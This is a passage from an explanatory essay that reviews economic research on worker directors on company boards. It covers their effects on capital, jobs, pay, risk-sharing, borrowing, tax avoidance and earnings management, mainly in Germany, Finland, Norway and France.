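If hold-up were a serious problem, shareholders would put less capital into firms with worker directors. In the German data, these firms have more capital, but accounts of how much more differ widely. The NBER, an American research organisation, summarised the first version of the German study in *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020). According to that summary, firms with worker directors had capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger than firms without. In 2026 Jäger and Schoefer reported only "slightly higher capital intensity", meaning slightly more capital per worker.

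The estimate did not shrink between versions. The first version used a larger sample of firms over more years, which suited a study of company finances. The authors switched to a smaller sample that they could match to social security records when they later decided to concentrate on pay. In that sample, fixed assets such as buildings, machines and patents were still roughly 55 to 75 percent higher in firms with worker directors, depending on the method.

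The intervals, however, are very wide, and for the largest of these estimates the interval runs from 13 percent lower to more than three times as high. By the same method, fixed assets per worker were 80 percent higher, with an interval from 5 percent higher to about three times as high. Some other findings from the first version, including a larger share of income going to capital, moved closer to zero in the new sample.

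The milder wording probably reflects this imprecision, and evidence from other countries supports it. In Finland, capital per worker rose by about 4 percent, with an interval from −6 to +14 percent, which excludes anything like the early German figure. In Norway, Blandhol and colleagues found no change in investment. They found some sign that fixed assets fell after firms gained worker directors, but gave it little weight because they had tested many outcomes and one might look significant by chance.

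A collapse in investment looks unlikely. For total fixed assets in the German firms, none of the main intervals includes a fall of more than about 18 percent. A smaller fall remains possible, but it would be much milder than Jensen and Meckling predicted.

If worker directors lead firms to hold more capital, shareholders may not welcome it. Workers may favour new machinery because it makes a plant harder to close. Managers often like running a bigger company, so workers and managers could agree to retain cash that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. In 2004 Berthold Huber, a worker director at Siemens, told a German newspaper that shared governance opposed shareholders' short-term interests and aimed to secure the company's future through investment and innovation.

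A patient shareholder might say that too, even though it sounds like a different objective. Jäger and colleagues found no fall in profits in the German firms, but their data do not include dividends, and most of these companies have no share price. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the extra capital served shareholders or came at their expense.

### Jobs and productivity

Estimates from the 1994 reform are too imprecise to show much about jobs. The interval for the effect of worker directors on employment in the German firms runs from about 20 percent fewer workers to 37 percent more. About one worker in ten left each year, and worker directors made no clear difference to that rate. Norwegian firms that gained worker directors also showed no significant change in employment or in the rate at which workers left.

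The clearest effect on jobs comes from Finland, where the law took effect at the start of a recession in which unemployment rose from 3.5 percent to about 16.5 percent. In the larger firms, the share of workers who left each year and became unemployed or otherwise stopped working fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about 14 percent, relative to the smaller firms. Most such departures are probably layoffs. Moves straight to another job, which are more often voluntary, hardly changed.

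This result depends on how Harju and colleagues calculated it. The 2.2-point fall appears when they compare each firm with its own past. When they compare group averages instead, the fall is between 0.2 and 0.6 points and is not significant. One possible reason is that slightly more of the larger firms survived the recession. If the law helped some struggling firms stay open, their layoffs would count in the larger firms' average, while smaller firms that closed would drop out of theirs. Comparing each firm with its own past partly corrects for this. The 2.2-point fall also held up after a correction for testing many outcomes.

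Value added per worker, a measure of productivity, rose by 6.7 percent in the larger Finnish firms (confidence interval about 0.6 to 12.8 percent). This fits Freeman and Lazear's argument about shared information. Productivity rose by more than pay, so the gain did not all go to workers. But the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant in the simplest version of the comparison, and it is not listed among the results that survive correction for multiple tests. The result is promising evidence for consultation, but it comes from one country in unusual circumstances.

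A more recent test comes from France, where Mina and colleagues studied a 2015 reform with a threshold of 1,000 employees. At the firms that had to add worker directors, fewer employees quit or were dismissed, and the firms made less use of fixed-term contracts.

Fewer fixed-term contracts may mean that more people have secure jobs, or that a firm is protecting its permanent workers by no longer hiring temporary staff, which would be worse for people looking for a job. The French findings matter partly because worker directors evidently do not cause conflict over wages even in France, where, as Jäger and Schoefer point out, labour relations are much more adversarial than in Germany or Finland.

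### The 31 percent discount

Those results provide little evidence about boards on which workers hold half the seats. *Class Struggle Inside the Firm*, by Gorton and Schmid, found that large listed German companies with such boards traded at a 31 percent discount to those where workers held a third of the seats. If the difference in board seats caused the whole discount, moving from a third to half would reduce the value of a €1 billion company to about €690 million.

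The missing €310 million did not go into higher pay per person. As Blandhol and colleagues note, Gorton and Schmid found no significant effect on average wages. The company might have kept more staff than shareholders wanted, so that workers gained some of what shareholders lost. It might have become less efficient, which would have benefited nobody. Or investors might have valued it less regardless of who sat on its board.

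Selection could easily produce a discount. A German company reaches parity when it employs more than 2,000 people. Suppose two companies have the same sales, but one employs 1,800 people and the other 2,300. The second needs more staff to do the same business, and its shares may be worth less for that reason alone. Researchers can adjust for size, but sales and headcount measure size differently, and headcount triggers parity. Firms near the threshold also cross it in both directions, so this year's headcount is an imperfect guide to the rules a firm has operated under.

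Parity also comes with a bigger board. A German stock corporation with 1,990 employees can have a supervisory board of three, while one with 2,010 must have at least 12 members. Comparing firms on either side of this threshold therefore measures the combined effect of more worker directors and a larger board. Large boards may be slower to decide, and each member may feel less responsible for the result.

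German law raises the minimum board size to 16 members above 10,000 employees and to 20 above 20,000, while the workers' share stays at half. This makes it possible to separate the effect of board size from that of worker directors. Jenter, Schmid and Urban found in *Does Board Size Matter?* that legally required increases in board size lowered firms' performance and market value. Some of the harm that Gorton and Schmid attributed to worker directors may therefore come from the size of the board. A legislator could avoid that part of the harm by giving workers half the seats on a small board.

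The behaviour of firms also makes a 31 percent loss hard to believe. If passing 2,000 employees cost the shareholders of a €1 billion company €310 million, they would have a strong incentive to keep it below that threshold, and many companies should have just under 2,000 employees. Researchers looked for such a cluster and did not find one. Managers, who decide on hiring, may care less than shareholders about the share price, but a loss this large should still cause some clustering.

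Research on pay at parity is inconsistent too. Harju and colleagues cite estimates that raising workers' share of board seats from a third to half changes pay by anywhere from −3.1 percent (Kim, Maug and Schneider) to +6.6 percent (Redeker). Parity may well cost shareholders money, but the 31 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Why are the effects so small?

The most convincing explanation is that shareholders can outvote worker directors, but even this has only indirect support. There is evidence against several of the other explanations.

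The German results from 1994 cannot be explained by avoidance, in which the firms with most to lose escape the rules and leave behind firms that show small effects. Politicians reached their compromise only weeks before the law passed and set the cut-off at the day after the law was published, so founders had little chance to delay registering. Jäger and colleagues found no surge in registrations after 10 August and no unusual shift towards stock corporations. An older company cannot shed its worker directors by re-registering as a new one. Shareholders challenged the cut-off as arbitrary, but Germany's constitutional court upheld it in 2014.

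Larger companies have another way to limit worker representation. A German company can convert into a European Company, a legal form created by the EU, and keep the worker representation it had at the time. The rule protects existing seats, but it also means that a company that converts with 1,900 employees can generally keep workers at a third of the seats after it passes 2,000. If the companies most worried about parity convert, research on the companies that remain under parity will understate the effect it would have had on those that left. Avoidance is therefore a more serious problem for studies of parity than for the studies of small firms.

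The board's distance from wage decisions may matter a little, but it does not explain why the results in Germany and Norway are so similar. German supervisory boards do not set wages, so a worker director on one might have little chance to raise them. But Norwegian companies have a single board that is closer to daily operations, and gaining worker directors did not raise pay there either. Supervisory boards also have some indirect influence over wages, for example when they help decide whether a company joins an employers' association and so accepts its wage agreements.

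Worker directors with a third of the seats lose any vote on which the shareholders' side is united. With half the seats, they usually still lose such votes because the chair has a casting vote. Germany's older law for coal, steel and mining gave workers more power. Jäger and colleagues cite Svejnar (1981), who found that its introduction in 1951 raised average wages in those industries by about 6 percent.

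One would expect this pattern if votes matter. But Svejnar compared whole industries, and wages in steel and mining may have risen for other reasons in the 1950s. A better test would compare firms where workers held a majority of the seats with otherwise similar firms where they held a minority. Board laws do not provide such a test, although worker cooperatives come closer.

Finnish representatives' own accounts also suggest that they lack power. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them in 2020. Fewer than one in five thought they could influence wages, and fewer than one in 20 thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Only about a fifth of those invited responded. Finnish representatives also often have no vote, so German worker directors may well have more influence. In a 2013 European survey, representatives in Germany did report much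 more influence over major decisions than those in Finland. Yet the estimated effect on pay is no larger in Germany, so the extra influence German worker directors get from holding a third of the votes does not seem to raise wages.

Jäger and Schoefer suggest that many European workers already have an informal say in how their workplace runs, which leaves less for a board seat to add. If so, worker directors should have larger effects where workers otherwise have little say. In 2015 survey results reported by Harju and colleagues, Finnish workers rated their say at work higher than workers in any other European country surveyed, while German workers gave some of the lowest ratings. But Finland has the clearer gains in productivity and job security.

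People in different countries may answer such questions differently, and the Finnish recession may have made consultation unusually valuable. Two countries are also far too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, this explanation does not fit the results well.

Worker directors might add little because unions and works councils already do the same job. If so, they should have larger effects where those institutions are weak. Jäger and colleagues divided the German firms by how common union wage agreements were in their industry. Where agreements were less common, the estimated effect of worker directors on the pay premium was still about zero.

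The results for works councils were the opposite of what was predicted. In industries where councils were common, companies with worker directors had pay premiums about 3 to 4 percent higher, while the estimates were slightly negative where councils were rarer. Neither result is statistically clear, and the data covered only how common councils were in each industry, not whether a particular firm had one. If the pattern is real, worker directors and works councils make each other more effective, perhaps because someone who sits on both can use what they learn in the boardroom when negotiating at the plant.

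**Control of information.** Managers prepare the board's papers and can settle a matter before it reaches the meeting. One Finnish representative told Harju and colleagues that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Others said that poor cooperation or a lack of trust from managers was an obstacle. But German representatives who sit on both the board and a works council told interviewers that the board seat gives them information they would not otherwise have. This evidence comes from interviews and surveys. A direct test would compare firms whose worker directors have the same votes but different access to information, and none of these reforms made that comparison possible.

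Worker directors may not be trying very hard to raise pay. In the Finnish survey, representatives most often called good working conditions and avoiding layoffs important goals, and somewhat fewer said the same of good salaries. These priorities fit the Finnish and French results, which both show more effect on job security than on wages. A board on which workers had more votes might therefore do more to protect jobs than to raise pay.

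## Do worker directors make firms take less risk?

German companies where workers hold half the board seats seem to protect skilled workers' jobs in downturns, and they make fewer acquisitions. But they carry more debt, and their profits fall further when their industry shrinks, so they may be safer for skilled workers without being safer for shareholders.

Workers risk losing their jobs or part of their pay. The firm risks being unable to pay its debts. People outside the firm may suffer from its accidents, pollution or collapse. A decision can reduce one of these risks while raising another. If a struggling chemical company keeps all its staff through a recession, their jobs are safer for now, but the company is more likely to run out of money. If it saves money by skipping maintenance on a storage tank, the jobs and the company may both be safer for a while, but the neighbours are in more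 danger.

### Jobs and pay

*Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) examines what happened to jobs at the plants and offices of 142 large listed German companies from 1990 to 2008 when the rest of their industry was shrinking. It counts an industry as in a slump if employment at other companies fell by at least 5 percent and did not recover the following year. About 6 percent of the observations came from slumps.

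At companies without parity, a slump cut employment by about 9 percent a year. Companies with parity kept about 8 percent more of their staff (95 percent interval roughly 1 to 15 percent), so their employment hardly fell. Most of the companies without parity still gave workers a third of the seats, so the result mainly shows the effect of going from a third to a half. It also suggests that a third of the seats gave workers little protection.

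At companies without parity, a slump reduced skilled manual jobs by about 11 percent and unskilled manual jobs by about 6 percent. Parity offset the whole loss of skilled jobs but made almost no difference to unskilled ones. White-collar staff also kept their jobs.

Companies without parity cut skilled manual jobs more deeply than unskilled ones, even though they too have reason to keep workers who are hard to replace. That reason alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why companies with parity held on to skilled workers. Kim and colleagues think the explanation is who sits on the board. They found no unskilled manual workers in the workers' seats in 1990, 1999 and 2008, although companies rarely reported the occupations of the union officials who held about a fifth of those seats. Worker directors represent unskilled employees too, but the boards seem to have protected the groups that the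 worker directors came from.

Workers appear to have accepted lower pay in return for this insurance against job loss. Median pay at a plant was 3.3 percent lower when its parent company had parity. If worker directors had simply become powerful enough to block layoffs, there would have been no reason for pay to fall. The estimate for the least qualified workers was about the same size, though not statistically significant. If it is right, they earned less without being insured against job loss.

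The premium looks too high for the protection that the study measured. Of every 1,000 workers at companies with parity, about 58 work in an industry in a slump in an average year, and parity saves 8 percent of those jobs, or between four and five. If all 1,000 accept 3.3 percent less pay, they give up 33 annual salaries, or about seven years' pay for each job saved. This rough calculation leaves out any jobs that parity may protect in milder downturns. Part of the pay gap also probably has another cause, such as a change in who works at the plant. Redeker's estimate for parity, mentioned earlier, even points to higher pay.

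The layoff result has a weakness too, because company size may explain part of it. The median company with parity had 10,458 employees in Germany, compared with 1,318 at the median company without it. Very large employers may avoid layoffs for reasons unrelated to their boards, for example because closing a plant draws politicians' attention. When Kim and colleagues let the effect of a slump vary with company size, the estimated protection fell from 8 to 6 percent and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

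They also compared companies close to the 2,000-employee threshold. There, parity raised employment in slumps by about 15 percent, but this estimate is based on only 314 observations. When they looked only at companies even closer to the threshold, the estimate fell to 9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated protection was strongest with the threshold set at around 2,000 employees and weaker with false thresholds on either side, which would not be expected if it were a general effect of company size.

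*Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees* (Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp, 2025) studied the introduction of parity under the 1976 Act instead. It found that labour costs became less responsive to revenue, specifically in industries with high staff turnover. Firms in those industries can normally shrink their payroll by not replacing people who leave, so a board that protects jobs can make more difference there. We cannot tell from total labour costs whether a company protected jobs, hours or pay. And because the Act covered only large companies, the result could also reflect another change that affected them in the late 1970s. Still, two studies of different decades suggest that parity makes a company's labour costs harder to cut.

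### What shareholders take on

Operating leverage measures how strongly a firm's operating profit responds to a change in revenue. It is high when most costs stay the same however much the firm sells. Suppose two firms each have revenue of 100, spend 40 on materials and 50 on wages, and make a profit of 10. Both spend more on materials when sales rise and less when they fall. One firm also adjusts its payroll to sales, while the other keeps the same staff in good years and bad.

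| | Revenue 90 | Revenue 100 | Revenue 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable payroll: wages | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Adjustable payroll: profit | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Fixed payroll: wages | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed payroll: profit | 4 | 10 | 16 |

When revenue falls by 10 percent, profit falls by 10 percent at the first firm and 60 percent at the second. If each firm owes 5 in interest, the second can't pay the interest out of that year's profit. By protecting its workers, it has moved the risk to its shareholders and, in a bad enough slump, to its lenders.

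Lower wages make up for some of this. If the second firm's workers accept 3.3 percent less pay, its payroll drops to about 48.4 and its profit rises by about 1.6 every year. Its shareholders then earn more on average than those of the first firm, but in the bad year they still make only 5.6 instead of 9.

Both German studies found higher operating leverage under parity. The average return on assets, a measure of profitability, was about 7.5 percent in Kim and colleagues' sample. A slump that hit a company's whole workforce reduced this return by 3 percentage points without parity and 6.6 points with it. The company's market value relative to its assets fell by about 7.5 percent without parity and nearly 17 percent with it.

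Over good and bad years together, they found no significant difference in profitability or market value and concluded that lower wages roughly compensate shareholders for the extra risk. A null result is weak support for that conclusion, since the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Petry (2018), in *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth*, found that news about the 1976 Act reduced the share value of affected companies by up to 1.5 percent relative to other companies. This is far less than the 31 percent discount that Gorton and Schmid reported, but it suggests that investors did not expect workers to cover the full cost of parity.

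Parity may also hurt people looking for work. When an industry was growing, plants without parity expanded their workforce by about 4 percent, and plants with parity by about half as much. Managers have reason to hire cautiously if they know that layoffs will be difficult.

### Debt and solvency

Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016), in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage*, found that German companies with parity borrow more and pay less interest, even though higher operating leverage should make a company a riskier borrower. Their main sample consists of 103 non-financial companies with 1,500 to 2,500 employees between 2005 and 2013. Debt averaged about 52 percent of debt and equity combined, and parity raised that share by 11 to 14 percentage points. In a separate comparison around the 1976 Act, the increase was 4 to 5 points.

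Lin and colleagues argue that worker directors unintentionally help the banks that lend to their company. Like workers, a bank gains little when the company's gamble pays off and may lose a lot when it fails. Worker directors who resist gambles therefore make the company a safer borrower, and the bank lends it more on better terms.

Companies with parity paid interest margins 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points lower, had longer to repay and faced fewer conditions. If shareholders were instead adding debt on purpose, so that workers would see less spare cash to ask for, lenders would charge more to cover the added risk. The effect on debt also mostly disappeared at companies where a bank owned shares. A bank with a stake can already influence the company from the inside, so it has less need of worker directors.

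The interest result is weaker than the debt result. It comes from 253 loans to 61 companies of all sizes, and large companies may borrow more cheaply for reasons Lin and colleagues could not fully control for. The debt result comes from companies near the threshold, and it stayed between 11 and 15 points even when they narrowed the range to 1,900 to 2,100 employees. They found no effect at false thresholds. But the debt estimate also includes any effect of the larger board that comes with parity.

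Companies with parity also made fewer acquisitions. When they announced one, their share price did at least 2 percentage points better than other buyers', which suggests that their boards were stopping bad deals more than good ones. In *Worker Directors*, a survey of the German evidence, Addison and Schnabel (2009) similarly saw promise in worker directors as monitors of management, though they thought the best share of seats was probably below half.

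Lin and colleagues also found that profits and cash flow varied less under parity, which seems to conflict with the deeper falls in profit that Kim and colleagues found in slumps. The two samples differ, since most of Kim and colleagues' companies with parity were much larger. Both results could also be true of the same company. Its board might avoid risks that managers choose, such as acquisitions, and still be slow to cut costs when the whole industry shrinks. Its profits would then be steady in most years and fall sharply in a severe slump. Neither study tests this explanation.

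A company with steadier profits may be no less likely to become insolvent if it borrows more because of them. Suppose a company's operating profit varies between 40 and 160, and it owes 30 a year in interest. Under parity its profit varies only between 70 and 130, so the bank lends it more and its interest bill rises to 60. In the worst year it has 10 left after interest either way. These studies measure borrowing and volatility, but to find out whether parity prevents insolvency, researchers would have to compare how often companies fail.

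Workers also depend on a company's solvency when it has promised them a pension. In *Employee Representation and the Risk of Corporate Pension Plans*, Heusel found that German companies with parity reduced the risk that their pension plans would hold too little money to cover their promises, and the risk that the plans would lose money on their investments. Both risks matter to workers, for whom a pension is delayed pay, and to the company, which may have to make up a shortfall. Heusel also relies on the legal rules about which companies must have parity, so differences between larger and smaller companies are a concern here too.

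### Research and innovation

A cautious board might cut research, which often fails and leaves little the company can sell. But workers who expect to stay for decades may care more about future products than shareholders do, since shareholders can sell their shares at any time.

There is little good evidence either way. Jäger and Schoefer still listed innovation as an open question in 2026. In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino (2025) compared German companies in 2023 and 2024 where workers held none, a third or half of the board seats. Those with worker directors invested slightly more in capital, but that doesn't measure research spending. The comparison also can't separate the effect of worker directors from other differences between the companies. The finding on acquisitions doesn't settle the question either, because a company that buys fewer competitors may spend more or less on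 its own research.

### Banks and people outside the firm

When a large bank fails, most of the damage falls on people who neither own it nor work there. Davies and Hopt (2018), in *Non-Shareholder Voice in Bank Governance*, give an estimate of $15 trillion for the production lost in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, about a fifth of the world's annual output. They also report wide agreement among researchers that banks with shareholder-focused governance lost more in that crisis.

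One explanation is that shareholders gain from risky lending in good years and do not pay for most of the damage in bad ones. Better information alone would not fix this. Davies and Hopt point out that stronger risk committees can leave a board better informed about risk but just as willing to take it.

Worker directors would not necessarily have made these banks safer. Bank employees lose their jobs if the bank collapses, so they have some reason to be cautious. But they do not bear the losses of taxpayers or of businesses that can no longer get loans, and some of them earn bonuses when risky lending pays off.

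Arnaboldi, Casu and colleagues (2020), in *The performance effects of board heterogeneity*, studied 77 listed banks in 20 EU countries from 2007 to 2015. Banks with employee representatives on the board performed better, but the advantage disappeared when those representatives held a large share of the seats. The researchers measured risk by how much a bank's performance varied, and found that having employee representatives, women, foreign directors or a wide spread of ages on the board seemed to affect risk only when the minority group was substantial. They adjusted for bank size and lasting differences between countries, but had no reform that changed only some boards, so the results could reflect which kinds of banks have such boards rather than what the boards do.

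Employee share ownership has a clearer link to bank safety. Tran's *Three essays on bank board composition and effective corporate governance* (2021) found that European banks had a lower risk of insolvency and fewer bad loans when their employees owned more of the shares. But this is not evidence about worker directors, because employees with shares have savings as well as a job at stake and may never sit on the board.

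None of these studies measures rare, very large harms. A bank can report steady profits for years while it makes the loans that later ruin it. Even after it collapses, its accounts show only its own losses, not the harm to everyone else.

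## Do worker directors reduce harm to outsiders?

Companies with worker directors tend to pay somewhat more tax than similar companies without them. French companies also became more likely to pay executives for meeting social and environmental targets after workers joined their boards, though this does not show that anyone outside the company is better off. Worker directors seem to oppose harmful practices mainly when those practices also threaten jobs.

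In the invented project described earlier, workers without shares ignored a loss of 15 to outsiders. To find out whether real worker directors do the same, researchers need cases in which one harmful practice also hurts the workforce and a similar one doesn't. They have found some in tax avoidance and inflated profits. When a company avoids tax, other taxpayers pay more or public services get less money. When managers inflate its profits, people who lend to it or buy its shares may lose money. Some ways of avoiding tax or inflating profits eliminate jobs, while others create work.

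### Inflating profits

*Monitoring or payroll maximization?* (Gleason, Kieback and colleagues, 2021) studied listed German companies with fewer than 1,000 domestic employees from 2009 to 2015, including companies above and below the 500-employee threshold for worker directors.

Managers can raise reported profit by making more goods than the company sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of €1 million a year and the company sells 10,000 units. If the factory makes exactly 10,000, each unit carries €100 of the fixed costs, and the whole €1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 12,500, each unit carries €80, so only €800,000 counts against this year's profit and the other €200,000 is counted in the value of the unsold stock. Reported profit rises by €200,000, although the company has sold no more units and has spent extra on materials and wages.

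Managers can also raise this year's profit by cutting administrative spending, which includes office staff and training. Workers gain hours from overproduction, but they lose jobs, pay or training to these cuts.

A director who simply wanted honest accounts would oppose both practices, while one who mainly wanted to protect jobs and pay would oppose the cuts but accept the overproduction. For comparison, Gleason and colleagues also looked at manipulation through accounting estimates, such as how much the company expects to lose on unpaid bills. These estimates rarely affect jobs directly.

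Average effects could be misleading because managers sometimes understate profit, for example by piling losses into one bad year so that the next looks better. A watchful board would restrain managers who overstate profit and correct those who understate it, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. Gleason and colleagues therefore used quantile regression, which estimates differences at several points in a distribution, not only at the average. At the 90th percentile, for example, it takes the level of manipulation that only a tenth of companies with worker directors exceed and compares it with the level that only a tenth of similar companies without them exceed.

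The table gives the estimated difference between companies with and without worker directors, as a percentage of total assets.

| Way of raising profit | Where companies did it least (10th percentile) | Where companies did it most (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting estimates | +4.1 | −5.1 |
| High production | +9.3 | +14.9 |
| Low administrative spending | +1.5 (not significant) | −5.0 |

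Companies with worker directors made less extreme accounting estimates at both the high and low ends, although the result at the low end is only weakly significant. This is what one would expect if worker directors check the figures. Where cuts to administrative spending were deepest, these companies cut less, but there was no sign that they trimmed spending where it was already generous. They also produced more throughout the range, even among companies with the highest production relative to sales.

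The pattern fits directors who monitor managers but stop when monitoring would mean less work for their colleagues. But the production result has another possible explanation. The researchers measured overproduction by comparing a company's production costs with those of others in its industry, after allowing for sales. A factory with thin profit margins would therefore appear to overproduce even if it sold everything it made. Companies above the 500-employee threshold may need more labour for each euro of sales. The result comes from only 235 observations, each covering one company in one year, and only 80 of those were of companies with worker directors.

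### Taxes and the risk of losing jobs abroad

Tax planning also sometimes threatens jobs. A company can lower its tax bill by moving a factory to a low-tax country, or by moving only the profit on paper and leaving the factory where it is.

Gleason and colleagues compared each company's effective tax rate (tax expense divided by pre-tax profit) with the average for companies of similar size in the same industry. They then grouped the companies by foreign sales, reasoning that workers would see a company expanding overseas before any jobs moved there. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much higher or lower the tax rate was at companies with worker directors.

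| | Where companies paid a high rate for their peer group | Where companies paid a low rate for their peer group |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −8.1 | +7.0 |
| Low foreign sales | −9.8 | +4.6 |
| High foreign sales | −5.4 (not significant) | +8.2 |

At companies with low foreign sales, worker directors were associated with less extreme tax rates, both high and low. At companies with high foreign sales, they were associated with less tax avoidance where it was most aggressive, but there was no clear sign that they helped reduce high tax bills. Gleason and colleagues conclude that worker directors block tax planning, or fail to promote it, when it might send jobs abroad. They found similar patterns when they measured the risk to jobs by foreign subsidiaries or foreign employees instead of foreign sales.

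The monitoring these researchers call good can be bad for the public. A board that helps an overtaxed company pay 8 points less serves its shareholders at the treasury's expense. *The impact of corporate governance on corporate tax avoidance*, a review of 79 articles, likewise finds that effective governance steers companies towards the amount of tax avoidance that is best for the firm, which is probably much higher than the amount that is best for other taxpayers.

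The change in worker directors' stance is also less certain than it looks. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the gap between companies with low and high foreign sales is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, at either the high-tax or the low-tax end. The difference could easily be chance, even where one estimate is significant and the other is not.

A comparison of financially strong and weak companies better supports the idea that these directors were protecting jobs. Gleason and colleagues divided the sample by a standard score of bankruptcy risk. Among the stronger companies with high foreign sales, those with worker directors paid a tax rate 12.2 points higher at the low-tax end. Among the weaker ones, the difference was only 1 point and not significant. If a company might fail, the cash saved by avoiding tax may protect more jobs than the avoidance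 endangers. The gap between 12.2 and 1 is harder to attribute to chance, although the researchers made many comparisons and one of them could look striking by luck.

They also checked whether companies with worker directors were less likely to have subsidiaries in tax havens, and found no difference. This is the closest measure in their data of harm to outsiders, since a subsidiary in a tax haven can cost the public revenue without moving any German jobs. The check is crude, because it does not measure how much profit passed through those subsidiaries.

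The results for cash taxes are more favourable to the public. Companies with worker directors paid a larger share of their profit in these taxes at most points in the distribution. Gleason and colleagues think pensions are part of the reason, because a pension promise reduces reported profit immediately but reduces the tax bill only later. If so, some of the extra tax is simply paid earlier, and reflects generosity to staff rather than concern for taxpayers.

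All these comparisons are between different companies, because at most two companies in either sample gained worker directors during the study, too few to compare the same firms before and after a change. Companies with and without worker directors had similar market values but differed in other ways. In the tax sample, physical assets such as buildings and machines made up 30 percent of total assets at companies with worker directors and 15 percent at the others. Intangible assets such as patents and brands made up 7 percent and 18 percent, respectively. A company can usually move a patent to a low-tax country much more easily than a factory, so these differences could affect its taxes regardless of who sits on the board.

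Gleason and colleagues adjusted for such differences. They also repeated the analysis at false thresholds between 600 and 1,400 employees and mostly found no effect, which makes a general effect of company size less likely. But their comparison is looser than the earlier regression discontinuity, because it includes companies far from the 500-employee threshold and does not adjust for how outcomes change with headcount. They advise caution in interpreting the results.

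An earlier version of the study separated the company's own employees on the board from outside trade unionists. According to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Workers As Directors Affect Tax Aggressiveness, Earnings Management*, both groups were associated with better monitoring, but only the company's own employees were associated with the protection of payroll. A possible explanation is that outside unionists have less to lose from a particular company's decisions. The difference would matter for reform, because a law could reserve more of the workers' seats for people from outside the firm. But the published paper omits this comparison, which is therefore weak support for such a law.

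### Workers on the audit committee

A board's audit committee oversees the company's accounts and often its tax policy. German law sets the workers' share of board seats but does not require companies to put workers on this committee, so worker directors can have more influence over the accounts at one company than at another with the same share of them.

*Essays About Corporate Governance, Strategy, and Performance* (Fligge, 2024) includes a study, written with James Chyz, Marc Eulerich and Miles Romney, that uses this variation. It covers taxes at about 330 listed German companies and earnings manipulation at 407, between 2006 and 2017. Companies with a worker on the audit committee had an effective tax rate 2.4 percentage points higher than comparable companies without one. They also paid 3.7 percentage points more of their pre-tax profit in cash taxes, or about €3.7 million more on a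 profit of €100 million. Other features of worker representation, such as having an employee as the board's deputy chair, had no clear link with taxes.

Both German studies link worker directors to smaller cuts in spending, but their findings on overproduction differ. Gleason and colleagues found more overproduction at companies with worker directors. Fligge and his co-authors found less where a worker sat on the audit committee. They suggest that employees know enough about operations to spot managers who are manipulating production.

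Both studies may be right. The first covers small companies where workers hold a third of the seats, while the second includes many large ones where workers hold half. Worker directors at a large company might have better information, or care more about its long-term health than about a few extra shifts. Sitting on the audit committee might also change how directors behave, because members share responsibility for the accounts. Fligge and his co-authors add that the chair of the supervisory board cannot use a casting vote on this committee, so workers may have more power there than on the full board.

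However, companies that put workers on the audit committee may already be more careful with their accounts. They are also mostly large. A worker sat on the committee in 81 percent of observations for companies with more than 2,000 employees, 32 percent for those with 501 to 2,000, and 1 percent for smaller ones. Before adjustment for other characteristics, the three groups had almost the same effective tax rates relative to their peers, though the smallest companies paid a lower share of their profit in cash taxes, 3.3 percentage points less than the middle group and 2.1 points less than the largest. Small and large companies differ in many ways besides their audit committees, so the finding of higher taxes depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences.

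A statistical test showed no sign of this problem. But the test assumes that the number of people a company employs in Germany affects its taxes only through its board. This seems doubtful, because a company with most of its staff in Germany may have fewer opportunities to report profits elsewhere.

Their criticism of the other study's method is fair, though. They point out that about 8 percent of companies with fewer than 500 domestic employees had worker directors, while about 29 percent of those with 500 to 2,000 had none. Gleason and colleagues recorded who actually sat on each board, so they did not assume that companies followed the legal rule. But if companies partly choose whether to follow it, comparing those above and below the threshold does less to rule out selection.

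*Board Level Employee Representation and Tax Avoidance in Europe* (Vitols, 2023) found that companies with worker directors had higher effective tax rates, in a sample of 2,343 listed European companies from 2012 to 2017. Vitols considered whether worker directors might watch managers more closely or might use their votes to form coalitions with managers or shareholders, and his analysis favours coalitions. If he is right, the number of seats matters, because worker directors have little to offer an ally without votes. However, countries that require worker directors also differ in their tax laws and enforcement, so the comparison is reliable only if it adjusts well for those differences.

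Other kinds of stronger governance can have the opposite effect and lower a company's taxes. Kiesewetter and Manthey (2017), in *The relationship between corporate governance and tax avoidance*, compared German companies just above and below the cut-off between the DAX and MDAX stock indexes. They found that strong governance lowered the tax rates of DAX companies, and they link this to the influence of institutional investors. The study did not test worker directors, but it is a reason to doubt that better oversight of managers alone would explain higher taxes, since shareholders who watch managers closely may want the company to pay less.

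Workers might also dislike tax avoidance for its own sake. Gleason and colleagues cite research in which employees reacted badly to news that their company avoided tax. They also describe how the board of Stanley Works, an American toolmaker, approved a plan to move its legal headquarters to a tax haven, but protests by employees and customers stopped the move. Such attitudes could explain why companies with worker directors have somewhat higher tax rates, but not why they are just as likely as other companies to have subsidiaries in tax havens.

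### What boards pay executives to pursue

Executive pay contracts also show a board's priorities, because they specify which results earn an executive more money. Worker directors who want a company to do less harm can try to tie part of the chief executive's bonus to that goal.

The best causal evidence comes from France. In *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability*, Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux (2025) studied laws of 2013 and 2015 that required large companies to add worker directors. The requirement reached companies at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences analysis. Worker directors made companies significantly more likely to tie top executives' pay to non-financial criteria, such as social and environmental targets. The effect was larger where worker directors sat on the committee that sets pay.

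This is stronger causal evidence than the German tax studies provide, because it follows companies through a change in the law. The result for pay committees is less secure, because companies that put a worker director on that committee may already be more willing to use such targets.

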